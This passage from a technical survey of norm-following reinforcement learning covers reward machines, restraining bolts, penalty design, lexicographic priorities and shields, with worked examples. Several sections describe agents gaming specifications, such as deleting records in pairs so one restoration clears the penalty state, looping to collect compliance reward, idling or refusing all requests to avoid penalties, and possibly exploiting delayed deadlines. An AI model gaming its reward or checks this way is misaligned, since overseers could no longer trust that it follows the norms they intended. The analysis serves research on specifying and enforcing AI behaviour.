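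Q-learning treats the reward as a black box, even though a person wrote the machine that produces it. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the machine's structure in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every step, CRM computes the reward and next state the machine would have produced from each of its other states, and updates the value estimates for those states too. If the robot enters the office before it has found any coffee, ordinary Q-learning learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. CRM also learns how to get to the office, which the robot will need to know once it has coffee.

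These extra experiences are accurate because the machine's state does not affect how the environment responds to an action. CRM with a table of estimates still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair infinitely often.

A second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), trains a separate policy for each transition in the machine. It often learns faster at first but can end up with a worse result. For example, the policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee station even if another station would make the whole trip shorter.

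In the original experiments, both methods beat Q-learning on the office tasks and on a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. The gap was widest for a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points. By the end of training, CRM completed nine laps per run on average. HRM completed about six, because its robot ran into each point at full speed and overshot. A standard algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps. HRM did better than CRM on another task, a long run past several landmarks with a large reward only at the end. The extra updates take time. When all ten Minecraft tasks were trained together, CRM needed 49 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 minutes for plain Q-learning.

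### Machines written by language models

Engineers wrote the machines and labelling functions for those experiments by hand. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to write both from a task description, while a second model criticises the drafts and a person can correct them. An agent trained this way learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, whereas the same learning algorithm made almost no progress when rewarded only for the diamond. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) writes the machine's conditions directly over the agent's observations, so it needs no separate labelling function, and it matches the results of earlier methods.

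*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward machine and a vision-language model to label images. The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. One test task contains a prohibition: pick up three balls in a given order and never pick up a box. The agent succeeded 56% of the time, compared with at most 18% for agents trained without a reward machine. The training runs used the experts' machines, so these success rates include errors in labelling but not in translating the instructions. Labelling errors cut success on one robotics task from 97% to 53%.

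This work makes reward machines much easier to write. However, a machine that matches an expert's can still reward something the expert did not intend. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines in general do not stop an agent from finding unintended ways to maximise reward.

### A machine for N1 and N2

The records agent's first two norms need only two non-terminal states. As before, d means the agent deletes a record without approval, r means it restores the record, and c means the day closes. Suppose each run lasts one day and at most one of these events happens at each step.

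An unapproved deletion lets the agent close a request at once, which earns a reward of 10. The agent keeps this reward even if the record is later restored. Restoring a record has a reward of −3 because it takes time. The company subtracts 6 for violating N1 and 20 for violating N2.

| State | d | r | c | None of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 10 − 6 = +4, go to Owing | −3, stay in Clear | 0, end | 0, stay in Clear |
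| Owing | 10 − 6 = +4, stay in Owing | −3, go to Clear | −20, end | 0, stay in Owing |

Suppose there is one request and approval will not arrive today. Without discounting, the agent's three options are worth:

- **Wait for approval:** 0
- **Delete and restore:** 10 − 6 − 3 = 1
- **Delete and leave deleted:** 10 − 6 − 20 = −16

The machine handles N2 well. Once the agent has deleted the record, the penalty is 3 for restoring it and 20 for leaving it deleted, so the agent restores it. The single temporal formula for both norms gave the agent no incentive to restore it.

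The best policy, however, violates N1. It deletes the record, incurs the penalty and then restores the record. If the penalty is x, deleting and restoring is worth 7 − x, so waiting is the better choice only if x exceeds 7.

As with the drone's playground penalty, a large enough reward gained through the violation can outweigh any finite x. The labels in this example are correct and the machine works as written, but it doesn't express the prohibition the company wanted.

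The company could set the penalty higher than any reward the agent could gain from a deletion. If the agent can earn at most 500 points in a day, a penalty of 501 rules out every deliberate deletion. But the agent will still trade reward against the risk of an accident. Suppose a script speeds up its work but has a 1% chance of deleting a record each time it runs. The expected penalty is about 5 points, so the agent will run the script whenever the time saved is worth more than that. An infinite penalty would not help, because every policy with any chance of a deletion would be equally bad, and an agent with unreliable tools would have no reason to be careful. Restraining bolts, which attach rewards and penalties to LTLf formulas, also let the agent trade violations against reward. Lexicographic methods try to avoid this by ranking norms strictly above reward.

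### Deleting in pairs

Like the automaton for N2, the machine does not count deletions, and the agent can profit from this. Suppose the company has raised the penalty for violating N1 to 8, which makes a single deletion unprofitable: 10 − 8 − 3 = −1. If there are two requests, the agent can delete two records and restore one:

2 × 10 − 2 × 8 − 3 = 1

One restoration returns the machine to Clear, so the agent never loses the 20 points for the record that is still missing. The more records it deletes, the more it gains. The penalty must be at least 10 to prevent the agent from gaining by any number of deletions. The agent is both accepting penalties for violating N1 and gaming the specification of N2, because the machine treats the duty to restore as fulfilled while a customer's record is still missing.

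An engineer could add a state for each number of missing records up to some limit. Tracking *which* of 20 records are missing takes about a million states, one for each possible combination. With no limit on the number of records, no reward machine is enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, and "as many restorations as deletions" is not such a pattern.

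Some later versions have more memory. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, which gives access only to the most recent item. The machine could count the deletions not yet restored by adding an item for each deletion and removing one for each restoration. If the items were record names, however, the agent would have to restore the records in the reverse order of their deletion. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables, which could hold a record's name until the agent restores that record. The paper leaves open exactly which tasks its machines can express.

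### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Without a reward machine, an ordinary reward cannot express some simple norms. Suppose the records agent handles one duplicate for Smith and then one for Jones. It may archive or delete duplicates, but it must treat both customers alike, so the acceptable policies are to archive both duplicates or to delete both.

Suppose a Markovian reward makes these two policies optimal. One archives Smith's duplicate and the other deletes it, so both actions must be optimal for Smith's duplicate, and likewise for Jones's. But then archiving Smith's and deleting Jones's is also optimal, which the norm forbids. So no Markovian reward can make the two acceptable policies better than all the others.

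The example adapts a proof in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. The paper also gives a simpler case, in which no Markovian reward captures the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that one of the counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no observer could tell them apart. The case of Smith and Jones is more serious, because the mixed policy treats real customers differently. Abel and colleagues also ran experiments with small random environments and found that, under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward. They provide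 an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Even when the algorithm finds one, that reward may not work in other environments. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A company that tuned its agent's reward in one office could not assume that the same reward would produce the same conduct in another.

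Abel and colleagues deliberately exclude rewards that depend on history, so their result does not apply to reward machines. A reward machine can record what the agent did with Smith's duplicate and penalise the agent for treating Jones's differently. For the grid task, it needs one state for each direction to record the first move. Another solution is to use several reward signals at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some combination of Markovian rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

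### Rewarding an infinite trace

A program can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, and a reward machine can then give the agent a reward at the end of a run that satisfies the formula. Tasks that never end are harder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines are less expressive than LTL because they cannot specify conditions on an infinite sequence. For example, the formula GFb requires the agent to back up a database infinitely often, so a run that satisfies it has no last step at which a machine could give the reward.

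An automaton for infinite traces marks some of its transitions as accepting. In the simplest kind, a Büchi automaton, a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often. A Rabin automaton also has rejecting transitions, which it may take only finitely often. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed using Rabin automata to define rewards, with positive rewards for accepting transitions and negative rewards for rejecting ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the specification with certainty, then under suitable settings every reward-maximising policy does too.

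Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this scheme can fail to find the best policy. One difficulty is that the reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, while the specification requires only that they never stop occurring. Suppose the agent can choose between two backup systems. The first always makes a backup every ten steps. The second makes a backup at every step, but there is a 50% chance that it is broken and never makes any. At one point per backup, the first system earns 0.1 points per step and the second averages 0.5. An agent that maximises reward picks the second, which satisfies GFb with only 50% probability.

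Hahn and colleagues repaired the method by using a type of Büchi automaton with no rejecting transitions. At each accepting transition, the run has a small chance of ending with a fixed reward. A policy that keeps making backups eventually collects this reward, and more frequent backups do not increase it. As the chance of ending approaches zero, the agent's expected reward approaches its probability of satisfying the specification.

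The reward usually arrives very late, which slows learning. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) redesigns the reward to reduce this delay. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) develops a method for tasks that continue indefinitely.

### How much experience is enough?

A correct reward determines which policy is best, but the agent must still find that policy by trial and error. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when an algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. They require the algorithm to have at least a 1 − δ chance of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps this takes may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and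 the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

They prove that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas that every trace satisfies or violates within some fixed number of steps. "No deletion in the first 100 steps" is such a formula. G¬d is not, because the agent might delete a record at any later step, so the guarantee does not cover N1 on an infinite trace. It does not cover N2 either.

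To see why, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that usually have no effect. With a small probability p, one leads permanently to a good state and the other permanently to a bad state, and the agent does not know which is which. It will eventually reach the good state if it always picks the right action, and the bad state if it always picks the wrong one. Until the agent has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which action is right.

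For the agent to have a 1 − δ chance of learning the right policy, the number of trials N must satisfy:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a 95% chance, this is about 2,300 trials if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, it cannot tell how many trials are enough. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms, and all needed many more samples as p fell. The records agent would face the same problem if one of its tools corrupted its permissions once in a million uses and so made unapproved deletions inevitable.

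A time limit avoids the problem. If the agent acts for at most 1,000 steps, an event with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has at most a 0.1% chance of happening during the run, so an agent that has never seen the event loses very little by ignoring it. LTLf alone is not enough, because a finite trace can be arbitrarily long. The company would also have to limit the length of each run. Alternatively, an engineer who knows the smallest transition probability in the environment can work out how much testing the agent needs.

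Yang and colleagues left open whether agents can learn reward machines with similar guarantees. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) offers a different kind of guarantee, which limits how much reward the agent loses while it learns. If later rewards are discounted, the environment and machine together also form an ordinary discounted MDP, for which suitable algorithms already exist. Discounting makes learning possible by giving little weight to the distant future, including any violations that occur then. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-point penalty 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.001 points today.

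## Punishing norm violations in reinforcement learning

The reward machine for N1 and N2 required an engineer to design its states and assign a number to every transition. With a restraining bolt, the engineer writes only a list of LTLf formulas and a number for each. A program turns each formula into an automaton, and the agent receives the numbers in addition to its ordinary reward. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient.

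### The original bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a bolt as a set of pairs (φᵢ, wᵢ), where φᵢ is a formula and wᵢ is a reward. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus wᵢ for every φᵢ that is true of the trace so far. It also observes the current state of the automaton for each formula, so it can act differently at different stages.

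The bolt and the agent may have different sensors. In one test, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It senses its own location and those of the food and the guests, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The bolt requires exactly one drink and one snack for every guest and no alcohol for minors, so it must track who each guest is, how old they are and what they have received. The robot has no access to this information, but it still learned to comply after about a minute of simulation with two guests.

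De Giacomo and colleagues prove that such an agent can learn a policy that maximises the combined reward. Their proof assumes that the bolt's observations would not help the agent predict what happens next. This assumption was reasonable at the party because the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seats should get soft drinks. If the guests swapped seats between runs, the robot would find out only afterwards that it had served alcohol to a minor. The records agent would have the same problem if only the bolt could see whether a request had approval.

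A policy that maximises the combined reward may still violate the formulas, either because the agent cannot satisfy them or because wᵢ is too small to matter. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance, even after training, and do not specify how large the rewards should be.

The bolt's main advantage for norms is that each formula has its own reward value. N2 became redundant when the company joined it to N1 in a single temporal formula, but as a separate entry in a bolt, it still affects the agent's reward.

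### Paying for a rule that does not apply

Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms because they are vacuously satisfied whenever their condition is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for satisfying this rule also earns reward when there are no pedestrians, so it may prolong its journey to collect more.

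Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a small version of the merchant game. The merchant starts in an area with bandits, and a rock, a tree and a market lie ahead. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it unloads at the market. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The bolt contains one formula, G(at_tree → ¬extract), with reward w. The merchant has three main options:

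- **Obey:** fight the bandits, mine the ore, leave the tree alone and sell the ore.
- **Ignore:** do the same but also fell the tree and sell the wood.
- **Stall:** stay with the bandits and keep trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts the merchant has taken too much damage, and the run ends with a loss of 50 points.

Their values are:

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + w(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(ignore) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + w(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − wγ⁴

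V(stall) = w(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying is better than ignoring the norm if:

w > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14

Obeying is better than stalling if:

w < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 59.99

No reward satisfies both inequalities, so the merchant either fells the tree or stays with the bandits. If the discount factor were changed to 0.8, any reward between about 76 and 123 would work, but the designers may already have tuned the discount factor to suit the merchant's main task.

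The first inequality assumes that the merchant loses only one payment of w by felling the tree. Under the original definition, the formula would be false for the rest of the run, so the merchant would lose six payments. Any reward between about 22 and 59.99 would then work. However, a merchant that had felled one tree would lose nothing more by felling others. If the payments resume after each violation, the merchant loses something for later violations too, but the lower limit on the reward goes back up to 103.14.

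De Giacomo and colleagues also allow a bolt to give its reward only at the end of a run. A single reward of 200 points for finishing without felling a tree would make obeying the best of the three options, although the agent would again lose the whole reward after one violation. The example therefore does not prove that rewarding compliance must fail, but it does explain why agents in Neufeld and colleagues' experiments went round in cycles to earn more reward.

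### Penalising violations

Neufeld and colleagues solve this by pairing each violation specification with a penalty, following Anderson's idea that a breach of duty brings a sanction. They call the result a normative restraining bolt. The agent gets only its ordinary reward as long as it violates nothing. In the example above, obeying is still better than felling the tree if the penalty exceeds 103.14, but the penalty no longer has an upper limit, because the merchant gains nothing by stalling.

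For N2, the formula F(d ∧ (¬r U c)) means that the agent deletes a record without approval and does not restore it before the day closes. The formula becomes true only when the day closes, so an agent that can end its run earlier still avoids the penalty.

N1's formula, Fd, stays true after the first violation, so the automaton must reset after each violation to give exactly one penalty per violation. After most violations, it returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, since the obligation is still in force. For N2, however, the reset means that once the day has ended and the agent has received the penalty for a deleted record, it has no further incentive to restore that record.

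Neufeld and colleagues treat a permission as a term that cancels a penalty. If the penalty for violating N1 is 6, the company can express N3, the exception for duplicates, by adding the pair (F(d ∧ u), +6), where u means that the record is a duplicate. Deleting a duplicate triggers both terms, which add up to zero. The company needs a similar term for N2, or the agent will pay a penalty for every duplicate it does not restore. The numbers must also stay equal. If someone lowers the penalty for N1 to 4 and forgets to change N3, the agent earns 2 points for every duplicate it deletes. (Even with equal numbers, an agent might create duplicates in order to delete them, a separate problem that a later section covers.)

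### The pacifist merchant

The experimenters tested the method on the full merchant game, in which earlier temporal formulas had either kept the merchant at home or let it walk into danger unnecessarily. The "pacifist" bolt has two norms:

- The merchant must not enter a dangerous area (penalty 5).
- If bandits attack it in a dangerous area, it must hand over its goods (penalty 120).

After 5,000 training runs, the merchant entered the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and handed over its goods. It then avoided the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area too, because after the first violation it would have incurred the penalty either way.

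The penalty for fighting is 24 times the penalty for entering a dangerous area. A penalty has to outweigh what the merchant gains by violating the norm, and fighting lets it keep all its goods, so the ratio doesn't mean that fighting is 24 times as bad. Neufeld and colleagues found both penalties by trial and error.

In another test, the merchant was allowed to extract wood only when it had none. It felled one tree, whereas an earlier merchant under a similar rule had kept felling trees and leaving the wood on the ground. The new formulas can refer to actions, so the experimenters could forbid extraction itself. In a third test, a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline made the merchant take a shorter, less profitable route to market.

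In the pacifist test, however, the experimenters had set the game to force the merchant towards the market. In their later work, when the merchant was free to move and the ban on dangerous areas was its only norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. Penalising violations removes the reward for idling, but idling may still be the easiest way to avoid a penalty. A records agent that refuses every request also complies with N1, N2 and N3.

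### Computing the penalties

The next version of the bolt replaces trial and error with a calculation. *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* treats each norm as a separate objective. For each norm, the agent learns to estimate how many violations will follow from an action, with later ones discounted. It also estimates the task reward as usual, and then picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

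Q(s, a) − w₁V₁(s, a) − … − wₙVₙ(s, a)

Here Q is the expected task reward, Vᵢ is the expected discounted number of violations of norm i, and wᵢ is the penalty for violating it. The agent can suspend a norm by setting wᵢ to zero. In one test, a permission to extract wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, felled the second and then stopped.

The paper calls a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well as possible on every norm at once. Theorem 1 states that such a policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Theorem 2 states that one exists if the norms do not conflict, meaning that in every state at least one action is optimal for all the norms.

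Theorem 1 follows almost directly from the definition, so the main question is whether the norms meet its condition. N1 and N2 meet it before any deletion, since an agent that deletes nothing without approval violates neither norm. The conflicting retention and privacy policies do not meet it.

Minimising the *discounted* number of violations can also lead an agent to commit more violations in total. If γ is 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, so an agent that must choose between these and one violation now will choose the two later ones.

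When norms conflict, the designer ranks them. The agent should first minimise violations of the top norm, then choose among the remaining policies by the second norm, and so on, with the task reward last. This is a lexicographic ordering. Theorem 3 states that a policy optimal under this ordering exists. Theorem 4 states that, with suitable penalties, any policy that maximises the combined reward is optimal under it.

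The algorithm finds those penalties in two stages. It first computes every policy that would be best under some choice of weights. It then solves a linear program for the smallest penalties that make the desired policy better than the others. For the pacifist merchant, it gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half those chosen by hand. The algorithm builds on earlier work by a group whose latest paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, applies similar methods to a self-driving car whose behaviour changes with the order of its values.

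In a test of conflicting norms, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. It had to cross one dangerous area to reach the market. It crossed that one and avoided the next, as the ranking required. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earned reward by selling goods at the market and needed only a small extra incentive to arrive on time. If so, the merchant follows the ranking partly because of market prices. If prices fell, the same penalties might keep it at home, and the designers would have to recalculate them.

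*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies conditions under which no single reward can represent a strict priority. This result is compatible with Theorem 4 because the computed penalties only have to pick out the best policy in one finite environment, not represent every comparison that the ranking implies.

For the two conflicting norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, although the game is a small grid. *LPPG-RL* (2025) describes such heavy computation as a general weakness of methods that search across different weightings, which become impractical for strict priorities as the number of objectives grows. Alcaraz describes an earlier agent of Neufeld's that did not need weights. It considered only the actions with the fewest expected violations and used reward to choose among them. But training was slow because the agent ran a theorem prover at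 each step, and it did not handle norms with deadlines.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a larger environment, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze has 55 food pellets and two ghosts, which kill Pac-Man on contact. Two power pellets temporarily make the ghosts edible. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet, 200 per ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it.

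The experimenters combined several norms:

- **Vegan:** do not eat ghosts.
- **Vegetarian:** do not eat ghosts, but the blue one is permitted.
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before reaching 100 points.
- **Penalty:** after eating a ghost, stop for one turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The experimenters trained agents with two standard algorithms. DQN (deep Q-networks) uses a neural network to make the estimates in Q-learning, while PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly. The agents received 83 facts about the game and the states of the automata. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary tests. They then evaluated the best combination with both algorithms, training 20 policies with each and playing 10,000 games per policy.

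| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games violating "hungry" | Games won | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 12% | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
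| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

The bolt worked very well with the vegan norm alone. Scores fell by less than the points Pac-Man had earned from eating ghosts, and Pac-Man won more games. The search found a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost, about eight times what a ghost is worth. Two rival methods that plan with an abstract model of the game had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. The bolt's advantage was less clear on the vegetarian norms, where DQN scored higher than both rivals but had 0.053 violations per game, compared with 0.03 for the better rival.

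"Hungry" conflicts with "vegan" but ranks above it, so the right compromise is to eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close to this. DQN's win rate fell to 18% with penalties that the search had tuned for PPO. Since DQN ate few ghosts and violated "hungry" in only 41% of games, it must have violated neither norm in about half of them. This is possible only if those games ended before Pac-Man reached 100 points, because the formula for "hungry" imposes no penalty until then, just as N2's deadline arrives only when the day closes. The DQN agents may have learned to exploit this delay, or they may have failed to learn the game. The study reports only that the conflict proved difficult for DQN.

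The "penalty" norm did not cause this problem. DQN never violated it, and PPO violated it about three times per thousand games. With this norm and a new set of penalties, DQN won 77% of its games, which suggests that the earlier collapse depended on the penalty values as well as the conflict.

The experimenters also trained DQN on images of the game. It learned the vegan norm, eating about one ghost per thousand games. It violated the vegetarian norms more often than the agents that received facts, because edible ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. Training failed when "hungry" and "vegan" conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the decision that caused it, so the agent struggled to connect the two. In all these tests the labels came from the game. If a labelling function made mistakes, the agent would be punished for some innocent acts and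 would escape punishment for some violations.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also argue against strict priority. If a self-driving car's norms are ordered lexicographically and avoiding collisions comes first, the car never leaves the garage, because any journey carries some risk of a collision and staying there carries none. This holds however small the risk and however important the journey.

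They therefore judge each trained policy by a score that weakens the ordering:

ζ = (average reward ÷ maximum reward) + Σ bᵏ × (1 − average violations ÷ maximum violations)

The sum covers all the norms, and k is each norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms can share a rank. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ordering by rank. The experimenters used the score with b = 10 to choose among penalties, while the agents trained on the penalties.

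For the car, suppose that driving earns 80% of the maximum reward and causes a collision on 0.1% of trips, that staying in the garage earns nothing, and that k is 1. If b is 10, driving scores 0.8 + 9.99 = 10.79 and the garage scores 10, so the car drives. If b is 1,000, driving scores 999.8 and the garage scores 1,000, so the car stays in the garage. But with b = 10, the car would still drive if it crashed on 7% of trips. By choosing b, the designers also decide how many collisions to accept, though this isn't obvious from the parameter itself.

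In Pac-Man, raising b led to slightly fewer violations of "hungry" but many more of the lower-priority vegetarian norm. Neufeld and colleagues reasonably conclude that a weaker ordering gives better overall behaviour in that game. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) relaxes priority more transparently. Its algorithm keeps every action that is within a small tolerance of the best on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second. A designer could set the tolerance directly as an acceptable increase in the risk of collision.

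### A limit instead of a penalty

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) object to fixed penalties for any requirement meant to be non-negotiable. They argue that designers should instead state a limit and train the model to stay within it.

One problem with penalising norm violations is that sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to the limit sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. If we instead minimise cos x + c sin x, where c is the penalty, the solution is π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 when c is above 1, which is stricter than necessary. The same can happen when an agent has one policy that never violates a norm and another that violates it constantly but earns more reward. A fixed penalty may favour one of these extremes when the designers wanted something in between.

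Finding a good penalty can also take many training runs. In one example, a search needed seven runs to make a neural network sparse enough, while a method that used the limit directly needed one. Such methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it when the model is below the limit.

Their third reason is accountability. If a company says that its agent may make at most one unapproved deletion per 10,000 requests, anyone can check the claim and see when the company relaxes the limit. Lowering a penalty from 1,637 to 1,000, however, may pass for routine tuning.

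Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model may exceed the limit when it is run on new data. Their main experiments also use classifiers, which do not plan ahead. An agent can treat a limit as an allowance, as the drone did with its tolerance for wind. Still, with a stated limit, the company would at least know how often its agent is allowed to violate N1.

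### Weighing norms against each other

The bolts weigh norms against a task reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, had earlier weighed norms only against each other. Their vacuum-cleaning robot has no separate reward, and even its duty to clean is a norm. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
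| Do not interrupt a person who is talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

The robot cannot satisfy all of these norms, because a person keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. The probability of satisfying every norm is therefore zero under any policy, so maximising it would not help the robot choose between policies. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm at any step for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, which keeps the norm's automaton in its current state for that step. Neufeld and colleagues borrowed this idea for resetting maintenance obligations.

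In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the water will soon evaporate. The penalty is 2.97 for waiting and 200 for damage, so the robot waits. In another, there is broken glass on the floor. The penalty for leaving it for even one step is at least 5,001, because a person may walk in and get hurt, so the robot vacuums up the glass even though this damages it.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting the call carries an expected penalty of 3.96. After the warning, the person can avoid the glass, so the robot never cleans it up. With a discount factor of 0.99, suspending the cleaning norm forever carries a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning.

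This result depends on the discount factor. If it were 0.995 and the weights stayed the same, suspending the cleaning norm forever would carry a penalty of 200, for a total of about 204, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz doubt that future wrongs should count for less than present ones.

Unlike a strict ranking, weights let many small violations outweigh a large one, which avoids the problem of the car in the garage. They also make conflicts easy to explain, since the robot can report which norms it suspended and what penalties the alternatives would have carried. But the designers chose the weights by hand, the robot needs a complete model of its environment, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. The bolts need no such model to train an agent, although calculating penalties for the ordered version is also exponential. Kasenberg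 and Scheutz do not discuss contrary-to-duty obligations or permissions.

Scheutz's group later developed ways to infer the weights, and then the norms themselves, from the behaviour of people who follow them. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, report that these methods worked only in small environments. Their newer agent watches demonstrations of a task, such as shopping in a supermarket. If the demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of those as permitted, and everything else as forbidden. It then learns the task using only the actions that are not forbidden.

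The agent committed no violations in the shopping task, even during training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties usually has to violate a norm to discover the penalty. However, Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their agent may mistake an efficient habit for a duty. Their guarantee also assumes that actions always have their intended effects. Within those limits, no reward can lead the agent to break a rule, because the forbidden actions are not among its options.

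## Enforcing formal norms while an agent runs

An agent trained with penalties may still violate a norm when the reward is large enough. A company can instead leave the agent as it is and put a program between the agent and its environment to check each action before it takes effect. This is a form of regimentation, but the rule is a formula that can refer to earlier steps, so the program may allow an action at noon and block the same action at five because of what happened in between. The company doesn't have to choose a penalty, and it can change its norms without retraining the agent.

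### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the shield, an influential program of this kind, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Suppose, for example, that a company wants to enforce only N2 and that restoring a record takes an hour.

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, such as the one for N2 with the states Clear, Owing and Violated.
2. An engineer writes a simplified model of the environment, which lists the possible effects of each action on the labels. For N2, the model needs the time of day and the length of each action.
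3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches Violated.
4. The program works backwards from the losing positions. It marks a position as unsafe if, whatever the agent does, the environment can reach a position that is already marked. It repeats this until it finds no more. Owing a restoration with less than an hour left is unsafe, although the agent has not yet violated N2.
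5. While the agent runs, the shield blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe position. It allows an unapproved deletion at noon but not in the last hour of the day. If the record is still missing an hour before the day closes, the shield blocks everything except restoring it.

A shield needs no information about how the agent learns, so engineers can combine it with any learning algorithm. In most of the original experiments, agents learned better behind a shield. But they may come to depend on it. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's tests, agents that had trained on reward alone behind a shield rarely complied without it.

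The main drawback is that someone has to model when each action is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that this is unavoidable if the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment. The game described above also leaves out probabilities, so a shield for N1 blocks any script that might delete a record without approval, however unlikely the deletion.

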